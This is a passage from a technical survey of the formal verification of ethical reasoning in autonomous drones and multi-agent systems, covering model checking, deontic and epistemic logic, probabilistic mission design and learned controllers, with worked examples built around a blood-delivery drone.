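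Bremner and colleagues connected a verified ethical layer to a physical robot in 2019. Their layer can request more options when the existing ones aren't good enough, whereas ETHAN does so only when it has none left. Dennis and Fisher describe how the team verified the layer using Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as a test policy. AJPF checked two or three tasks at a time, covering every way one task could be better than, worse than or equal to another under each law. The robot selected a task that broke the third law, which requires it to protect itself, only when every alternative broke the first or second.

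ETHAN is still used as a teaching example. The textbook *Verifiable Autonomous Systems*, by Dennis and Fisher, has a chapter on ethical decision-making that includes ETHAN's code and a sample verification. The code for the emergency landing is also public, so other researchers can run the check with different ranks or plans.

All these designs depend on information about what each option would do. Dennis and Fisher observed in 2018 that the existing case studies either used very simple methods to produce this information or took it ready-made from an "oracle". Fisher (2015) had similarly described agent verification as covering what a system tries to do and why, not what it actually does. For the blood drone, AJPF can prove that the agent prefers a field tagged as empty to a road, but another source has to supply the tag.

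## Ethical labels and scores inside the verified model

ETHAN's designers put their ethical ranking in the agent's program and used the model checker to test whether the agent follows it. Other researchers have put the ethics elsewhere, so a "true" result from their checks means something different.

Suppose the blood drone's designers want to rule out landing in the park. They could:

- delete the link from s1 to s4, so that the model contains no such landing;
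- give each landing site a score, and have the drone use the scores to decide where it may land; or
- leave the model as it is and try to prove that the drone's program never lands in the park.

"Person_risk never happens" might be true in all three cases. After the deletion, it is true because the designers removed the only way to reach the park. With scores, its truth shows that another site scored better and that the drone in the model acts on the scores. If the designers leave the model unchanged, its truth shows that the program avoids the park, whatever the reason.

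### Deleting forbidden moves

Ghosh and Smith (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, build the ethics into the links. They label every state with a triple of actions: one obligatory, one permissible and one forbidden. A placeholder, F∅, fills the forbidden slot when nothing there stops the drone from moving. Their algorithm then constructs the model:

1. Link every state to every other state.
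2. Label each link. A link is "admissible" if the triples at its two ends differ in at least one entry. It is "inadmissible" if the state it leaves has a forbidden action other than F∅.
3. Delete every inadmissible link, and add a loop to the state it left so that the state still has a successor.
4. Remove the labels and pass the remaining structure to the model checker.

A link can fit both definitions in step 2, in which case step 3 deletes it.

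For the blood drone, the aim would be to delete the link from s1 to s4. The checker would again work backwards from s4, but no other state would link to it, so the search would stop immediately. AG ¬person_risk would be true by construction, even if a fault in the real program sent the drone to the park on every tenth flight, because the model would have no link to represent those flights.

The smaller model would be accurate if the drone had a filter that reliably blocked such landings, but engineers would then need evidence that the filter was reliable. Waldner and colleagues' planner had such a filter, and it still let illegal pushes through because of perception errors.

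The loop in step 3 causes a different problem. An aircraft on a taxiway can stop in front of an obstacle and wait, but at s1 the blood drone is in the air with a low battery. A loop there lets it stay up forever, as the strong wind did in the earlier example, so AF(landed ∨ delivered) becomes false. Step 2 makes this worse if we apply it literally, because landing in the park is forbidden at s1 and every link leaving s1 therefore becomes inadmissible, including the one to the empty field. The drone could then never land once its battery ran low. Labelling each link by the action it represents would avoid this.

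Deleting the forbidden moves from the model also removes the violations that deontic logic was designed to handle. Every rule about what to do after a violation is then trivially true, because no run of the model contains a violation. For example, if landing in the park is forbidden, the rule "If the drone lands in the park, it raises an alert" would hold even for a drone that has no alarm.

### Six queries about a take-off

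Ghosh and Smith tested their method on a drone that has to taxi and take off at an airport with vehicles and buildings in the way. They adapted the scenario from Dennis and colleagues. The drone can stop, move forward, or turn left or right. It must move into take-off if it meets no obstacle, it is allowed to move forward, and it must not turn right at a distance of 100 if it meets obstacle 1.

In the resulting model, each state's triple consists of a movement, a distance and an obstacle, so the labels "obligatory" and "forbidden" no longer appear. The worked example of a safe route goes in stages from a standstill to take-off. Step 1 requires the model to link every state to every other, but it can't, because the drone could then skip these stages.

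They checked six CTL formulas with the model checker NuSMV, using between 3 and 40 obstacles:

| Formula | Question | Time, 3 obstacles | Time, 40 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| EF take_off | Can the drone take off? | 60 ms | 74 ms |
| EG(forward ∨ stop ∨ turn ∨ take_off) | Can it keep to these four movements? | 60 ms | 74 ms |
| EF stop | Can it be at a standstill? | 58 ms | 74 ms |
| EF(distance = 150) | Can it reach a distance of 150? | 57 ms | 76 ms |
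| AG(distance ≠ 250) | Does it never reach 250? | 102 ms | 116 ms |
| EF(obstacle = 2) | Can it meet obstacle 2? | 41 ms | 52 ms |

None of these formulas contains a deontic operator. The published results give the times but not whether each formula is true, though some answers are easy to predict. The drone starts at a standstill, so EF stop is true immediately. The four movements in the second formula are the only ones in the worked example, so that formula is true there too.

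EF take_off is more useful. A drone that meets an obstacle goes no further in this model, so any route to take-off must avoid all the obstacles. An engineer could find such a route by checking the opposite claim, AG ¬take_off, and using the counterexample as a plan. But EF take_off shows only that a safe route exists, not that the drone would follow it. Proving that the drone never meets an obstacle would require a formula such as AG(obstacle = none), which isn't among the six. If EF(obstacle = 2) is true, the drone can still reach obstacle 2. Ghosh and Smith treat stopping there as preventing the forbidden action, but a drone that stops against a building may already have hit it.

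Ghosh and Smith conclude from the running times that the method scales. Going from 3 to 40 obstacles increased the times by only 13 to 33 per cent, though part of each time may have been spent starting the program. But each new obstacle adds one branch to the model, whereas each new drone would multiply the number of states. Ghosh and Smith leave models with several drones, and models with uncertain motion, to future work.

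### Drones and commanders in one model

Abeywickrama and Ramchurn (2023), in *Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives*, use scores to represent ethics. They extend their 2019 study with Corina Cirstea of people and drones searching a disaster area for casualties and supplies. The model has 11 agents: three drones, three "bronze" commanders who watch the drones' video and can take manual control, two "silver" commanders who assign tasks, two planning programs, and the environment.

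Their tool, MCMAS, is a model checker for systems of several agents. It represents them as an interpreted system, in which each agent has four parts:

- private local states, such as "moving towards task";
- actions, which all the other agents can observe;
- a protocol, which lists the actions the agent may take in each local state; and
- an evolution function, which determines the agent's next local state from its current one and everyone's actions.

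If a drone that is moving towards its task climbs above 500 feet, its evolution function puts it in the state "above safe altitude". The commanders have the same four parts as the drones. A global state combines the local states of all the agents, and these global states form a Kripke structure. Separating local states from global ones makes it easy to add knowledge operators to CTL, because an agent can't distinguish two global states in which its own local state is the same.

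### Two ways to crash

In an ethical dilemma, each action has one consequence, and each consequence has a whole-number score. A negative score means some harm, and a score of zero or more means none. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn apply one of two rules to the scores. If u(A) is the score of action A's consequence:

- The utilitarian rule permits A when u(A) ≥ u(B) for every available action B.
- The do-no-harm rule permits A when u(A) ≥ 0.

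These rules are simpler than the moral theories behind them. A utilitarian would calculate the score from the welfare of everyone affected, whereas here the engineer supplies it.

One dilemma is a version of the trolley problem, the thought experiment about diverting a runaway trolley to kill one person instead of five. A drone is flying over a football stadium during a match, and its battery will run out in seconds. It can crash into the stadium, or climb above 500 feet and collide with a small passenger aircraft, which might survive. With illustrative scores of −10 and −6, the rules give these results:

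| Action | Score | Utilitarian rule | Do-no-harm rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash into the stadium | −10 | Refused | Refused |
| Collide with the aircraft | −6 | Permitted | Refused |

The do-no-harm rule permits nothing because both scores are negative. But the battery still runs out and the drone still comes down, so the designers need another rule to decide where. The utilitarian rule always permits at least one action, since a finite list of scores has a highest value, so its output never shows that all the options are terrible. It would still permit the collision if the scores were −1,000 and −999.

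The aircraft's score also depends on a calculation outside the model. Because each action can have only one consequence, the engineer has to combine the chances that the aircraft survives or is destroyed into a single number before the check begins. As in the headwind example, a small error in those chances can reverse the choice, and MCMAS cannot detect the error.

In another dilemma, a drone loses contact with its server. It can wait, crash into an empty field, or hit infrastructure, other aircraft, animals or people. Under the utilitarian rule, the model ranks a crash that damages only the drone above waiting, because the engineers judged that a very long wait puts other people at risk. They say engineers should base such scores on safety regulations or codes of conduct to reduce bias. A code might require operators to avoid harming people, but it probably won't specify whether hitting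 a stadium is worse than hitting a light aircraft.

### What the formulas check

When a dilemma arises, the drone in the model enters a state in which it evaluates the consequences, and then one that explains which actions the rule permits. One of the formulas requires these states to occur in the right order:

AG(evaluate_set1 → AX explain_set1)

Here "set1" is one possible outcome of comparing the scores, and similar formulas cover the others. If an engineer accidentally swapped the scores for the stadium and the aircraft, the drone would enter a different evaluation state and then the matching explanation state. The formulas would still be true, but the explanation would recommend the stadium.

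Abeywickrama and Ramchurn also note that these two states do not change any agent's behaviour. They are meant to show the engineer why an action is permitted or refused. A "true" result therefore means that the explanation matches the scores. Establishing that the drone acts accordingly would require checking a separate formula.

Other formulas concern control. After a drone loses contact, the silver commander must stop the team's other drone in the next step, and that drone must then go on standby. If a drone has to crash into either a public car park or the hangar that holds the team's equipment, it asks the silver commander for permission to hit the hangar:

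- AG(request → AX(authorise ∨ reject))
- AG(authorise → AX crash_hangar)
- AG(reject → AX crash_car_park)

These formulas establish that the drone obeys the commander, but not that the commander chose the less harmful crash. A commander who wants to protect the team's equipment can send the drone into other people's cars.

In their example, MCMAS produces a counterexample to a formula that requires the commander's authorisation, because the commander rejects the request. Rejection is one of the two replies the model allows, so the counterexample shows a conflict between the formula and the commander's options rather than a fault in the drone.

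Some formulas don't match their descriptions. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn describe one as requiring that when a drone is in an emergency, its bronze commander knows that they cannot take manual control. The published formula is AG(manual_request → K(bronze, manual_allowed)), where K(bronze, p) means the bronze commander knows p. It has no emergency condition and no negation. A closer translation would be AG(emergency → K(bronze, ¬manual_allowed)).

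If a drone on one team asks a drone on the other for its route, the second drone must answer when the first is in flight but may conceal its route when the first is on the ground. The paper models this as a question of control and uses a formula to check that a drone in flight gets an answer. It acknowledges that the situation could have been modelled as an ethical dilemma instead, in which case both the utilitarian and do-no-harm rules would have forbidden lying. Whether the same act is acceptable therefore depends on which part of the model handles it.

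### The size of the rescue model

The complete model has about 7 × 10^38 reachable states, and MCMAS took 9.5 seconds to check 31 formulas against it. MCMAS represents large sets of states symbolically; listing them at a million per second would take about 2 × 10^25 years. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn present this result as evidence that the method scales. It is impressive for a model of 11 agents, but one measurement can't show how quickly the checking time grows with team size.

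Abeywickrama and Ramchurn acknowledge other limitations. Engineers must know every action, consequence and score in advance. The model assumes that agents can observe one another's actions instantly, which is unrealistic for a drone that has just lost contact. The researchers also have no independent measure of whether the model has resolved a dilemma correctly. The engineer using the system judges this by inspecting the simulations and counterexamples. They had not tested the method with real drones or with the people who would command them.

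### Turning ranked rules into properties

Mermet and Simon (2016), in *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties in Multiagent Systems*, express ethical requirements as properties to be proved. They begin with an agent already formally specified as a tree of goals with a plan for each. They then generate extra properties from a set of moral rules and use a theorem prover to try to prove that the agent always satisfies them.

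Moral rules can conflict. In one of Mermet and Simon's examples, a car should drive no faster than 30 km/h on ice and no slower than 80 km/h on a motorway. No car can obey both rules on an icy motorway, so a proof that a car always obeys both would fail for any car that might drive on one. Mermet and Simon therefore add an "ethical rule" that ranks the moral rules, and use the ranking to produce properties that don't conflict.

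Suppose a drone should fly at 80 metres or higher over a crowd, and at 50 metres or lower near an aerodrome. If the crowd rule has priority, their method produces three properties:

1. crowd → height ≥ 80
2. (¬crowd ∧ aerodrome) → height ≤ 50
3. If there is a crowd near an aerodrome and some height satisfies both limits, the drone flies at such a height.

No height satisfies both limits, so the third property has no effect here. A drone over a crowd near an aerodrome must fly at 80 metres or higher. If the aerodrome limit were 100 metres, the third property would keep the drone between 80 and 100 metres. The lower-ranked rule thus applies whenever the drone can obey it without breaking the higher one. The ranking can depend on the circumstances, so the designers could give the aerodrome rule priority whenever a rescue helicopter is operating.

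Their main case study is about tact. Agent C can't attend a meeting on the date A proposed and must give a reason to both A and B. C should avoid hurting anyone and should tell the truth, but avoiding hurt takes priority. There are four possible reasons: C has a date with A's wife, C is ill, A is bad at organising meetings, or C has crashed a car B lent to C. The first and third would hurt A, and the fourth would hurt B. If C is ill, the properties require C to say so. If C has a date with A's wife, C has to tell A either that C is ill or that C crashed B's car.

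Mermet and Simon work out only the answers to A and note that the formulas for B are similar. If we work those out too, we find that C must tell B about the date while giving A a false excuse, because the truth about A's wife isn't on the list of reasons that hurt B. Neither moral rule covers gossip, and a designer who looked only at the ranking could easily miss this unwelcome result.

### When the prover fails

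A theorem prover can handle variables with unlimited ranges, such as speed, and can split a proof about an agent into small independent parts. Mermet and Simon chose this approach because the number of possible runs makes model checking difficult for complex groups of agents. But their properties are written in first-order logic, which is only semi-decidable. If a property follows from the agent's specification, a suitable prover can eventually find a proof; otherwise, the search may never end. If the prover stops without a proof, the engineer can't tell whether the agent breaks the rule or the proof was too hard to find. A model checker with a finite model and enough time and memory would settle the question, usually with a counterexample if the agent breaks the rule.

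The method also limits each variable separately. Mermet and Simon give the example of a car on ice whose safe speed depends on how sharply it is turning, so the rule would have to cover speed and steering together. A drone's safe distance from people similarly depends on its speed. In 2016, Mermet and Simon left studying the effect of this restriction to future work.

Mermet and Simon continued this work with Grégory Bonnet in *Vérification formelle du respect de valeurs morales dans les SMA* (2017). They attach each moral rule to a value, such as caution or honesty, and rank the values instead of the rules. The ranking is an input, and they say that constructing it is outside the article's scope. They still treat linked variables as an open problem.

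Bonnet and colleagues also propose using the method to assess agents whose developers had no ethical rules in mind. This would be hard with ETHAN's formulas, which refer to the agent's stored beliefs about its own ethical reasoning. A property such as "the drone flies at 80 metres or higher over a crowd" applies to any drone program with a suitable formal specification, whatever reasoning it uses.

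### Finding a fault that nobody expected

Suppose a typing error makes the blood drone's program choose the park when the battery runs low. If the designers have already deleted the link from s1 to s4, the check cannot reveal the error. If they have scored the sites correctly, the model can still produce the explanation that the field is permitted and the park refused, even though the drone goes to the park. They would discover the error only if they added a formula that compared the drone's action with the scores. If the ethics are in the properties instead, the prover fails to prove that the drone avoids the park, which gives the engineer a reason to look for a fault. A model checker with the same property and the original links would return the run s0, s1, s4.

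A mistake in the ethics itself is harder to find. If the designers rank the road above the empty field as a landing site, all three methods will accept a drone that damages cars unnecessarily. To catch this mistake, the methods need a requirement that doesn't come from the ranking, such as Dennis and Fisher's rule that the drone lands on the road only if no empty field is available.

Deleting links can still be informative if engineers then check what the drone is able to do. Suppose the field has flooded and the engineers forbid both the road and the park. With those links deleted, s1 has only a loop, and the checker returns false for AG EF landed, which shows that the rules leave the drone with no permitted place to land. The engineers could also search the scored model for every situation in which the do-no-harm rule permits nothing, or use MCMAS to check whether a commander can take manual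 control just as an intruder appears.

It therefore makes sense to run both kinds of check. The engineers should first keep every link that the drone's program could follow and test whether the program obeys the rules. They can then delete the forbidden links and test whether a drone that obeys the rules can still land.

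## Sensor error, belief and learned components

Both of these checks treat "empty field" as a fact about the world. A drone in flight has only its sensor readings, which may be wrong. Epistemic logic, the modal logic of knowledge and belief, distinguishes what is true from what the drone believes.

### A person in the long grass

Suppose the blood drone photographs a field before landing. In state e the field is empty, and in state h someone is asleep in the long grass. Both states produce the same picture. In epistemic logic, K p means "the drone knows that p". As with the landing at dusk, the drone knows only what is true in every state it can't tell apart from the actual one, so K(empty) is false in both e and h.

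Belief has its own operator, B. The formula B p ("the drone believes that p") is true at a state when p is true in every state that the drone considers possible there, and these need not include the actual state. The drone's beliefs depend on the assumptions its designers build in. If it assumes that a field is empty whenever the picture shows nobody, the belief links from both e and h lead only to e. B(empty) is then true at h, although someone is lying in the field.

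Knowledge satisfies the axiom K p → p, whereas belief usually satisfies only ¬(B p ∧ B ¬p), which rules out contradictory beliefs. The belief axiom is axiom D from deontic logic with B in place of O. *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes belief models as special Kripke structures and studies systems that, like this drone, form beliefs from partial observations.

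On these definitions, an agent also believes everything that follows from its beliefs, which logicians call logical omniscience. A real program may store "charge is 12 per cent" and "the field needs 15 per cent" without comparing them. Agent JPF avoids the problem by looking up beliefs in the agent's data. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) lists several repairs to the logic itself, but finds only a few tools that support both time and knowledge. It also describes an "agent safety logic" for aviation, which combines knowledge and belief with safety rules based on a flight manual.

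Now suppose an engineer specifies that the drone never lands where it believes there are people:

G(land → ¬B people)

The camera software adds the belief "people" whenever it detects someone in a field, and the program lands the drone there only if that belief is absent. A model checker can prove the formula by trying every pattern of detections. At h, the camera misses the sleeper, so the software doesn't add the belief and the drone lands on them. The formula is still true because it mentions only beliefs, and ETHAN's proofs have the same limit.

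G(land → B empty) is a little stricter than the first formula. If the camera fails and reports nothing, the drone has no belief either way, so the first formula lets it land and the second doesn't. Neither formula protects the sleeper. G(land → K empty) would, because whatever the drone knows is true. But if an occupied field can always look like an empty one, the drone never knows that a field is empty and may stay in the air until its battery fails.

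Knowledge operators are more useful when the uncertainty comes from missing messages. *Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems Modeled By Epistemic Process Calculus* (2025) applies them to a model of three armed drones attacking one target under ground control. The model's basic facts record which drones have received the attack command and which have struck the target, but not whether a drone has mistaken something else for the target.

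### One field in 883

Since the drone can't rule out a false belief, its designers have to decide how often they will accept one, and they need a model with probabilities to do this. A Markov chain is a Kripke structure with a probability on each link, where the probabilities on the links out of each state add up to 1. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) replaces CTL's "on every run" and "on some run" with a limit on the probability of a run having some property. For example, P≤0.001(F person_risk) is true at a state if the probability of eventually putting a person at risk from there is at most 1 in 1,000.

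Suppose 2 per cent of fields are occupied. The detector misses 5 per cent of people and raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of empty fields. For 100,000 fields, these invented rates give:

| | Reported empty | Reported occupied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 88,200 | 9,800 | 98,000 |
| Occupied | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |
| Total | 88,300 | 11,700 | 100,000 |

Of the 88,300 fields reported empty, 100 are occupied. That is 1 in 883, which just fails a limit of 1 in 1,000.

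A model checker gets the same figure by solving an equation. Let x be the probability that the drone eventually lands on someone. At each field, the drone lands on someone with probability 0.001, lands safely with probability 0.882, and moves on to another field with probability 0.117. So x = 0.001 + 0.117x, which gives x = 0.001/0.883, or about 0.00113. This is above 0.001, so P≤0.001(F person_risk) is false.

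If the drone inspected only one field and flew home after an alarm, x would be exactly 0.001 and the formula would be true. This is only because the drone would make fewer landings. The detector would be no better, and each landing would be just as dangerous. The engineer has to decide whether the limit applies to each flight or to each landing.

### Where the probabilities come from

Makarova and Abbas note that engineers often derive such limits from the failure rates of a system's components and a broader argument about acceptable risk. The detector's error rates would come from tests on labelled pictures, and the share of occupied fields from surveys or, less reliably, a guess.

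An error in these inputs changes the result almost proportionally. If 4 per cent of fields are occupied on a sunny Sunday, the risk rises to about 1 in 433. At the original 2 per cent, the drone would meet the limit if the detector missed fewer than about 4.4 per cent of people. If the detector missed 50 people in a test on 1,000 pictures of people, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 6.5 per cent, so the test couldn't settle whether the drone meets the limit. The model checker would still return a definite "true" or "false" for whichever rate the engineers entered.

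The inputs may also depend on one another. Suppose the drone takes two pictures of a field and lands only if the field appears empty in both. Multiplying the error rates for the two pictures assumes that the detector's errors are independent, in which case about 1 accepted field in 16,000 is occupied. But long grass that hides someone in the first picture probably hides them in the second. If it always does, the second picture doesn't reduce the risk from missed people.

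### Mapping where a flight is legal

Maps contain errors too. Kohaut, Flade and colleagues (2024), in *Mission Design for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles using Hybrid Probabilistic Logic Programs*, introduced Probabilistic Mission Design (ProMis), which calculates how likely a drone at each point on a map is to comply with a set of rules. It works in four steps:

1. Make many copies of the map, moving each road, building or park by a random amount.
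2. Measure the distance from the point to the nearest road in each copy and fit a normal distribution to the results. For a yes-or-no relation such as "over a park", count the copies in which it is true.
3. Put these probabilities into a logic program that contains the rules and other uncertain facts, such as the weather.
4. Add up the probabilities of all the combinations of facts that satisfy the rules.

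A sample rule in *Probabilistic Mission Design for Neuro-Symbolic Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Kohaut, Flade and colleagues, 2025) requires the drone to stay within 100 metres of its operator in clear weather and within 50 metres in fog. The chance of fog is 10 per cent, so a drone 80 metres away complies with probability 0.9 if we ignore map errors. If the drone must also be over a park, and 48 out of 50 copies of the map put it there, the probability falls to 0.9 × 0.96, or about 0.86.

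Both papers apply ProMis to maps of a city park, a bay, a road junction and a railway, and neither reports any flights. The percentages depend on the size of the map errors, which Kohaut and colleagues assumed rather than measured. They acknowledge that the method needs data on these errors and that it is still too slow for scenes that change quickly.

The 2025 version also accepts the output of a neural network. In the example, a network compares satellite pictures taken at different times and gives each pixel a probability that something has changed. It missed some construction sites but found a building that was not on the map. A score of 0.15 is a sound input only if about 15 in every 100 pixels with that score have changed. Neural networks' scores often fail this test, and Kohaut and colleagues don't report running it.

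A flight must comply along its whole route. *Hybrid Many-Objective Optimization in Probabilistic Mission Design* (Kohaut, Hohmann and colleagues, 2025) combines ProMis with a route planner and sets up its evaluation on map data for 169 square kilometres of Paris. The method clears a route for flight if the average probability of compliance across its waypoints exceeds a threshold. This is a poor test for a no-fly zone. With a waypoint every 5 metres, a 1-kilometre route has about 200. If the drone is certain to comply at 196 of them and certain to be inside the zone at the other four, the average is 98 per cent. The PCTL formula P≥0.98(G compliant) would reject this route, because the probability of complying throughout is zero.

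### A controller that allows for its own errors

A drone can also break a rule by drifting off a legal route. Kohaut, Divo and colleagues (2025), in *The Constitutional Controller*, flew a tiny quadcopter and recorded how far it strayed from its intended position. They then trained a neural network to predict the distribution of these errors from the drone's speed, heading and controller settings. They call this distribution "self-doubt". The controller uses it to average the probability of compliance over the places where the drone might really be:

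P_θ(C) = ∫ P(C | x) δ(x | θ) dx

Here C means that the drone complies with the rules, x is its actual state (including its position), θ stands for the flying conditions, and δ is the learned distribution.

Suppose the drone must stay 10 centimetres from a block and plans to pass it at 20 centimetres. If its sideways error has a standard deviation of 3 centimetres at low speed, it will almost certainly keep the required distance. If the standard deviation is 15 centimetres at high speed, the probability drops to about 75 per cent. A planner that ignores this error would treat the two flights as equally safe.

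The controller chooses a route by minimising the sum of −α log P_θ(C) and the travel time. The first term is infinite at any point where the drone is certain to break a rule, so the planner never chooses that point, but a large enough time saving can outweigh the finite penalty for a probable violation. The weight α sets how much the rules count relative to travel time, and the experiments used 2. Kohaut and colleagues write that setting α to 0 turns their controller into ProMis, but by their formula it would remove the rules and leave only travel time. To get ProMis, they would have to keep α above 0 and remove the self-doubt.

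They tested both systems on a real drone, a Crazyflie 2.1, which shuttled between two landing pads on a small course. Red blocks were no-fly zones, yellow blocks required a minimum distance, and green blocks had a speed limit of 0.8 metres per second. The drone could take a short, risky route through the middle, a medium one with the speed limit, or a long one without restrictions.

Each system made 15 flights at each of three speeds. ProMis always took the middle route. It had no crashes at 0.2 or 0.5 metres per second, but crashed in 11 of its 15 flights at 1 metre per second. The Constitutional Controller switched routes as the speed changed and had no crashes in its 45 flights. When it could also choose its speed, it slowed down for the green blocks and accelerated after them.

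This is good evidence that modelling the drone's own errors helps, but it doesn't prove that the drone is safe, and 45 flights are too few to show that crashes are rare. Even if the true crash rate at the highest speed were 18 per cent, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing no crashes in 15 flights. Showing with the usual 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 flights without a crash. The learned distribution also describes errors in the conditions of the training flights, so a strong gust could cause errors unlike any in the data. The controller gets the blocks' positions from a neural network that processes images, and if that network missed a yellow block, nothing would make the controller avoid it.

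### Neural networks in an exhaustive check

The decision layers in the earlier proofs consist of explicit rules and a limited set of beliefs, so a model checker can go through the cases. A neural network computes its output from many numerical weights, and it can have too many possible inputs to check one by one. Even a greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness, has about 10^24,082 possible versions. A solver can reason about whole sets of pictures at once, but many networks consist of units that switch between two modes, and the solver may have to consider each combination. A network with 300 such units has up to 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90.

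Perception networks are also hard to specify. An engineer can write the 500-foot rule as a formula about distance, but nobody has a formula about pixels that is true exactly when a picture contains a person. Engineers train a network to detect people because they lack such a formula.

Researchers have therefore proved narrower properties, for example, that small changes in the brightness of a particular picture never alter the network's answer. For a picture of someone in short grass, such a proof covers slightly lighter and darker versions of that picture, but not a picture of someone in long grass. It is easier to state what a control network should do, because its inputs can be a few numbers, such as distance and speed. However, verifying one requires tracking the network and the aircraft's motion together over many steps, and the approximations that make this feasible become less precise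 with each step.

The alternative is to model only the network's possible outputs, with or without error rates, and leave out its internals. *Formal Raising* recommends a similar approach for large language models. It calls verifying their internals unrealistic with current techniques and suggests specifying their interfaces and safety-critical decisions instead.

### Learning under an obligation

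Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding it, and a drone that earns rewards for fast deliveries may learn to take dangerous shortcuts. Makarova and Abbas keep the reward for the mission separate from the agent's obligations, which they write in PCTL. An obligation might require at least a 0.85 probability of reaching the goal without first entering a hazard.

Their model is a Markov decision process, in which the agent chooses an action at each state and each action leads to various states with known probabilities. A policy fixes the choice at every state and so turns the process into a Markov chain. The algorithm starts with a policy that meets the obligation, then visits each state in turn:

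1. For each action, it calculates the probability of meeting the obligation if the agent takes that action and then follows the current policy.
2. It discards the actions for which this probability is below the limit.
3. It picks the remaining action with the highest expected reward and switches to it if this improves on the current policy.

It stops when a full round produces no changes. Makarova and Abbas offer a proof that the final policy meets the obligation and that no single permitted change of action would increase its reward.

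The published proof appears to have a gap. The obligation applies from the start of the mission, but step 2 tests the probability at the state where the action changes. Suppose the blood drone must land safely with a probability of at least 0.9. It reaches its approach point with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails. From there, a careful approach always succeeds, while a fast one succeeds 95 per cent of the time and earns a higher reward. At the approach point, 0.95 is above the required 0.9, so the algorithm switches to the fast approach. The probability of a safe landing from take-off then falls to 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, and the drone no longer meets its obligation. The algorithm could avoid this by recalculating the probability from the start of the mission before accepting each change.

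The experiments used a four-state model and a six-state model, with no drone or neural network. The algorithm found the best policy on the smaller model, but in one test on the larger model it got stuck at a policy worth 26.03, when the best was worth 78.71. Occasional random choices helped it escape such policies. For an obligation to avoid a hazard, it found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs at any rate of random choice tested.

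The algorithm also assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in. Makarova and Abbas leave models with hidden states to future work, so the method doesn't yet cover a drone that can't tell an empty field from an occupied one.

### Checking values throughout development

*Formal Raising*, by Rolf Drechsler and Christina Plump, applies ethical checks during training as well as afterwards. It builds on "model raising", a proposal by Aydin and colleagues to teach language models values from the start of training instead of correcting their behaviour later. Drechsler and Plump add explicit properties that a program can check.

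Each property has a priority and may also be a strict rule. A short C program compares two actions priority by priority, much as ETHAN does. It rejects any action that breaks a strict rule if another action breaks none. If two actions have the same violations at every level, it reports that the ethical model ranks neither above the other. In one example, an attacker asks where someone is. Lying violates truthfulness (priority 50), but telling the truth violates the protection of life (priority 100), so the program ranks the lie higher.

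Developers could use these comparisons to label training examples, to reward a model for satisfying the properties, or to find difficult cases for later training. They could also keep the checker in the finished system to rank or remove proposed actions. A network trained on correctly labelled examples may still choose a forbidden action in a new situation. A checker that every action has to pass can block that action, provided its label is right.

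Drechsler and Plump demonstrate the comparison program on worked examples but only outline the training process. They report no trained model, no proof that the C program is correct, and no experiment with a drone. They acknowledge that a correct reasoner can reach the wrong outcome if its predictions are wrong.

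## Whether the formal rules say what people meant

A drone with perfect sensors and a correct reasoner can still do the wrong thing if its rules don't match what people meant by them. Validation is the search for such mismatches. A proof can't find them, because it only shows that the program satisfies the formula. Somebody has to compare the formula with what regulators, operators and the public intended, which they rarely express in logic.

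### One Rule of the Air, two formulas

The British head-on rule, which requires each aircraft to turn right, applies only when "there is danger of collision", but the formula that Webster and colleagues checked has no separate term for danger. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023) point out in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* that this approach relies on the formula matching the regulation's intended meaning, and that some passages in the Rules of the Air can be read in several ways.

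"Danger of collision" has at least two reasonable readings. The distances here are invented:

- Reading A: there is danger whenever an aircraft approaches head-on within 2 kilometres. The formula is G((head_on ∧ distance < 2000) → turn_right).
- Reading B: there is danger when the two aircraft would pass within 150 metres of each other if neither turned. The formula is G((head_on ∧ predicted_gap < 150) → turn_right).

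Suppose the blood drone is flying north, and another drone is flying south at the same height and speed, along a parallel line 300 metres to the east. The blood drone holds its course and the two pass 300 metres apart. This flight satisfies reading B, because the predicted gap is never below 150 metres, but it breaks reading A as soon as the drones are less than 2 kilometres apart.

Reading A is more dangerous here, although it looks more cautious. The other drone is on the blood drone's right, so if both turn right, each turns towards the other's path. If they each turn by 10 degrees when they are 2 kilometres apart and then fly straight, they pass about 50 metres apart. Reading B's weakness is that it relies on the other drone holding its course. If that drone turns late, the blood drone may have little time to react.

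A model checker can search for flights that satisfy one formula but violate the other. People who know what the rule is for must then decide which formula classifies those flights correctly.

An examiner can interpret the same vague wording while testing a human pilot or driver, but a program needs the interpretation in advance. Sogokon and colleagues describe how researchers at the driving-technology company Mobileye turned the duty of "reasonable care" into five rules for cars, including "Do not cut-in recklessly". Critics objected that the rules aim to keep the car from being at fault in an accident rather than to avoid accidents. Another team had to choose a precise meaning for "endangered" before it could formalise a German rule on overtaking. The Rules of the Air run to about 15,000 words and the drone studies cover only a handful of rules, so most of this work remains to be done.

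### The house that would not evacuate

Ethical rules can fail even when everybody understands each word. Dennis and Fisher used the ethical reasoning system Juno to develop a smart-home agent that can turn on the lights and attempt to evacuate the house. They wanted it to do both if a fire broke out at night, but its ethical rules forbade this.

The agent followed the principle of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology and concerns actions with both good and bad effects. Its model of the house contains four mechanisms, where ":=" means "is true exactly when":

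- lights_on := turn_lights_on
- people_can_see := lights_on ∨ daylight
- people_leave_house := evacuation_attempt ∧ people_can_see
- people_are_safe := people_leave_house ∨ ¬danger_in_house

Two consequences have scores. People being safe is worth +10, and the lights being on is worth −1 because they use electricity. The model also lists what each action is intended to achieve. Turning on the lights is intended to make the lights be on, and attempting an evacuation is intended to make people leave.

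The agent can do either action, both or neither. An option is permissible only if it meets five conditions:

1. The action itself doesn't have a negative score.
2. No intended consequence has a negative score.
3. At least one intended consequence has a positive score.
4. No negative consequence is a means to a positive one.
5. The scores of all the consequences add up to more than zero.

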